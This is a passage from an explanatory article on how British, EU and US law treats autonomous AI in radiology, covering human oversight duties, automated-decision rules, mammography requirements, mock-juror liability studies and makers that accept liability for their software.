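Nash and colleagues want the professions, companies, regulators and patients to agree on what safety standard would justify amending the regulations. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended broader reforms in September, and the government agreed on October 6 to take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). They include staged authorizations, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to a learner driver's plates.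 But the government's response makes no immediate legal changes, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes, so a human still has to evaluate the film for now.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's guidance, *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), similarly leaves responsibility for detection, diagnosis and reporting with the clinician, who must check every AI output.

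### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Data protection law is a second obstacle in Britain. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Nash and colleagues describe a right under the old Article 22 to opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so their account is out of date.

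The new articles relax the rules for most personal data but keep tight limits on health data. An organization may not use health data to make a significant decision about someone solely by automated means unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either required or authorized by law or necessary for a contract. The organization must tell people about such decisions and let them contest the decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

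This is stricter than an opt-out for a hospital relying on consent, because the hospital would have to ask each patient beforehand. Many patients might refuse, given how few people endorsed autonomous AI in the survey described earlier. It is unsettled whether a normal X-ray report counts as a "significant decision". The report may not be one for a job applicant with no symptoms, but it almost certainly is if it leads a patient's doctor to stop looking for cancer.

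A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. If a doctor signs 200 reports without opening an image, the reports may therefore still count as solely automated. The EU, which still has the original Article 22, has moved in the same direction. In 2023, its Court of Justice ruled that a company that produces a credit score can itself be making an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. By analogy, an AI report that a doctor nearly always accepts might count too, though the court has not decided a medical case of this kind.

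### CE marks and human oversight in Europe

ChestLink's CE mark covers autonomous use, while the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The two concern different things, so they are easier to reconcile than they seem.

A CE mark covers a device only for the purpose its maker has defined. ChestLink is marked as a class IIb device, the second-highest of four risk classes, and Oxipit may sell it to report normal films on its own. The mark doesn't entitle hospitals to use the software that way, because member states organize their own health care and decide who may practice medicine. The EU directive behind Britain's radiation regulations also makes clinical evaluation part of a health professional's clinical responsibility, and each country applies that in its own law. This helps explain why the same product can report on its own in Kaunas but not in Leiden.

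The AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

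None of this requires a person to sign every report. Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Two people generally have to verify the match. Lawmakers evidently chose not to require such sign-off elsewhere. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) report in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* that some readers of their scenarios believed the AI Act already makes a radiologist's sign-off mandatory. Article 14 does not require it, although national law may.

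A radiologist who reads a random sample of cleared films, tracks how many films the software clears, and can switch it off might therefore satisfy Article 14. The case for compliance is weakest on the power to disregard or reverse an output, which is of little use when nobody looks at the film. Under Article 14, oversight should also match the system's risk and autonomy, so a regulator could reasonably demand more for chest X-rays of patients with suspected cancer than for those of job applicants.

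These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need certification, including medical devices, and to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as recruitment software. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates. Products already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an old version of an autonomous product could remain outside Article 14 for years. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices out of the group to which these duties apply directly, which could leave oversight mainly to device law.

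### FDA categories and the mammography rule

The FDA classifies radiology software by the help it gives to the person reading the scan.

| Category | What the software provides | What the physician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | An alert, or a higher place in the queue | Reads every scan, flagged or not |
| Detection | Marks on suspicious areas | Decides what each mark shows and looks for others |
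| Diagnosis | An assessment of a finding, such as the likelihood of cancer | Makes the diagnosis |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks with an assessment of each | Makes the diagnosis |

A company can't turn one kind of program into another by changing the instructions. A triage program that began clearing scans would have a new intended use, and the company would need evidence and authorization for it. The retinal software described earlier belongs to a separate category for eye devices, in which the program itself gives the screening result. Its authorization shows that the FDA can allow autonomous diagnosis when the question is narrow and the maker has tested the software in the setting where staff will use it.

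LaRocco and colleagues note that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices acknowledged a range of AI roles but still described a human interpreting the output and making the final clinical decision. They also point out that the FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine. So if a radiologist signs AI drafts without looking at the images, it is mainly up to her hospital, her state's medical board and the courts to address it.

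Mammography is the exception, because federal law regulates the interpretation of images. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. Under the FDA's rules, that physician needs a state license and specific training. To stay qualified, the physician must normally have interpreted at least 960 examinations over the previous two years. The physician's name must appear on the report.

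An American clinic can therefore use AI to move a mammogram up the queue, as the San Francisco hospital did, or to support the physician who reads it. Unlike the AI arm of the Spanish trial, it can't let software clear low-risk mammograms alone. It also usually has no second reader to replace, unlike the Swedish clinics in MASAI. The physician requirement is in the Act, so the FDA couldn't remove it by authorizing a better program. Congress would have to change the law, and H.R. 238, the bill on AI prescribing, wouldn't change this requirement.

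### Following a wrong AI, overruling a right one

When a patient sues a clinician for negligence, the main question is usually whether the care was reasonable. In the United States, care is generally reasonable if a competent physician would have done the same in that situation. In England, a doctor generally has a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did and their view is logical. A court would consider AI advice as one of the circumstances, but would still apply these tests.

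| Situation | The patient's main argument | The main defence |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician follows a wrong AI | She should have seen the error | A competent colleague would have missed it too |
| A clinician overrules a right AI | The software warned her | She had a sound reason, such as an older scan |
| A hospital uses AI with no reviewer | It should not have trusted the software, or failed to monitor it | It chose a suitable product and audited it properly |

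A clinician who follows wrong advice from an AI can't use that advice as a defense. In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that existing law protects physicians who keep to the standard of care, whatever the AI recommends. Physicians are therefore legally safest if they use AI to confirm ordinary decisions and ignore its unusual suggestions, even though a better program could help most when its advice is unusual. The standard of care may also change. If most radiologists come to use a program that finds more cancers than they do, a patient could argue that working without it was negligent.

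Overruling a correct AI leaves a record that a jury can easily understand. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Within each case, only the information about AI varied.

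| Information given to the mock jurors | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is rarely wrong when it clears a scan | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with using no AI, rejecting a correct AI flag raised the share siding with the patient by 17 points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell by only six and two points, differences that could easily be due to chance. A radiologist therefore has more to lose by disagreeing with the software than to gain by agreeing with it.

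This gives some support to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' suggestion that fear of liability discouraged radiologists from rejecting flags. If a radiologist is unsure about a flag, calling it positive protects her from the most damaging accusation in court, but exposes the patient to the risk of unnecessary treatment. Most people sided with the patient in every version of the lung cancer case, though, so the AI was not the only influence on their decisions.

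Telling jurors about false alarms cut support for the patient by 24 points in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, support fell by six points, which may have been chance. A hospital should keep records of how often its software is wrong, because a radiologist who rejected a flag will look more reasonable if the jury knows that half of such flags were false at the time.

In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer described a drug-dosing decision to 2,000 American adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Participants judged physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of physicians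 who follow AI advice than Price and his colleagues expected.

Neither experiment predicts verdicts well. The participants read short descriptions alone, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors. The radiology experiment also covered only missed disease, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery. In England, a judge almost always decides clinical negligence cases without a jury, and NHS trusts normally pay the damages for their employees' mistakes. British hospital doctors therefore have more reason to worry about a complaint to their professional regulator than about paying damages.

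### When nobody reviewed the film

If software alone cleared a film, the patient has no human reader to blame. She could argue that the hospital bought a program unsuited to its patients, ignored a drop in accuracy, or failed to audit the cleared films. She could also sue the maker for selling a defective product. Nash and colleagues write that there is no established framework yet for deciding whether the hospital or the maker is liable. The instructions for commercial radiology software typically make the professional using it responsible for every resulting decision, which makes little sense when no professional took part.

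The film still exists, so experts can re-examine it and say whether a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. Even if one would have, that doesn't prove the software was defective. In the example of 10,000 chest X-rays, a program with 99% sensitivity cleared 30 abnormal films while working as its maker promised. A court would ask whether a radiologist was careful with this patient's film, but it might find only that the software met its advertised error rate. The patient could then go uncompensated even though a careful radiologist would have found her cancer.

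A revised EU directive on product liability should make some of these claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software. Patients have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively hard to prove one. The directive doesn't settle whether an error within the advertised error rate is a defect.

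Uncertainty about liability affects hospitals before anyone sues. Members of the British commission considered unclear liability a significant barrier to adoption, according to the minutes of their second meeting, published as National AI Commission. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents said the present legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. Respondents were probably already worried about the rules, but such broad agreement among patients, clinicians and companies is still striking. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that the commission recommended that makers and health care providers divide their responsibilities clearly by contract. That would help them settle disputes with each other, but a patient who never saw the contract would still need to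 know whom to sue.

### The dispute over nominal signatures

One way to fill the gap is to have a doctor sign everything. LaRocco and colleagues argue that this can leave clinicians liable for actions they can't meaningfully verify. In 2024, researchers including Tom Lawton, who led the Shared CAIRE simulation, warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for a system they don't control. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the British commission's recognition of this risk. Healthcare Management quotes her as saying that clinicians should not answer for risks they "cannot realistically manage".

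The more favorable version of the chest X-ray example supports them. In it, the software cleared 4,720 films, 30 of them abnormal. A radiologist who read each film for three minutes would need 236 hours, which would cancel the time saved by the software. Signing each after ten seconds would take 13 hours, but she would probably miss most of the 30 abnormalities, and her name would be on those reports. Her signature would give the hospital someone to blame but add only a little safety.

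In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, the radiologist Agten describes a pessimistic scenario for 2035 in which a large remote workforce reviews AI output at high speed, for little more than a resident's pay, because the software still needs a human signature. Beger and colleagues ask what should happen when the AI is wrong in a way the radiologist couldn't reasonably have caught. She wouldn't be negligent in principle, but her signature suggests that she examined the film, so in practice she would have to show that the hospital never gave her time to.

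The prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey accepted some responsibility when they had a real decision to make. The gap between the blame they assigned to organizations and to individuals was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and sent the case to a clinician, who then agreed with it. They assigned the clinician slightly less blame (0.16 lower on a scale from 0 to 5) when the AI had been confident. One respondent wanted payment for the risk: "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." Extra pay might be fair, but it wouldn't help clinicians catch more errors.

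The argument for requiring a doctor's signature is that someone must be accountable for the report. Software cannot lose a license, and in England and Wales it has no legal existence apart from the people and companies behind it. Without a named person, the software's maker can blame the hospital's old X-ray machine, the hospital can blame the maker's update, and the patient may spend years finding out which of them is right. Signing also gives the doctor a personal reason to object when management sets an impossible pace, and it gives the patient someone to contact.

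These are good reasons to name a person, but they don't require that person to sign every film. A hospital could name a senior radiologist who approves the purchase, sets the threshold, reads the audit results and can switch the software off. She would be responsible for decisions she makes herself. If an audit showed too many misses and she kept the software running, it would be fair to blame her. If a well-run service missed one faint nodule, the hospital and maker should compensate the patient without anyone first having to show that a doctor was careless. British law already contains part of this idea, since the employer's duties under IR(ME)R can't be delegated, but it doesn't yet allow films to go unread by a person.

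### Makers that accept liability

Some companies have agreed to take responsibility when their software works alone. The maker of IDx-DR, the retinal program, has said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic has also obtained malpractice insurance for its AI in the Utah pilot. In 2019, the AMA said that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage the risk of misdiagnosis and should accept the liability, for example by buying insurance.

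A maker's promise to accept liability for wrong readings puts the cost on the company that can improve the software, and gives it a reason not to exaggerate what its product can do. The promise also suits the retinal examination, because the family doctor usually can't check the photographs herself. But the maker won't necessarily pay if the clinic tested a patient outside the approved group, or if the software correctly advised a referral that nobody arranged, as happened to nine young people in the ACCESS trial.

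A hospital considering such an offer should read the exclusions and check the company's insurance limit. One undetected fault could cause the same error at hundreds of clinics, and a small company without enough insurance might go bankrupt before most affected patients filed a claim.
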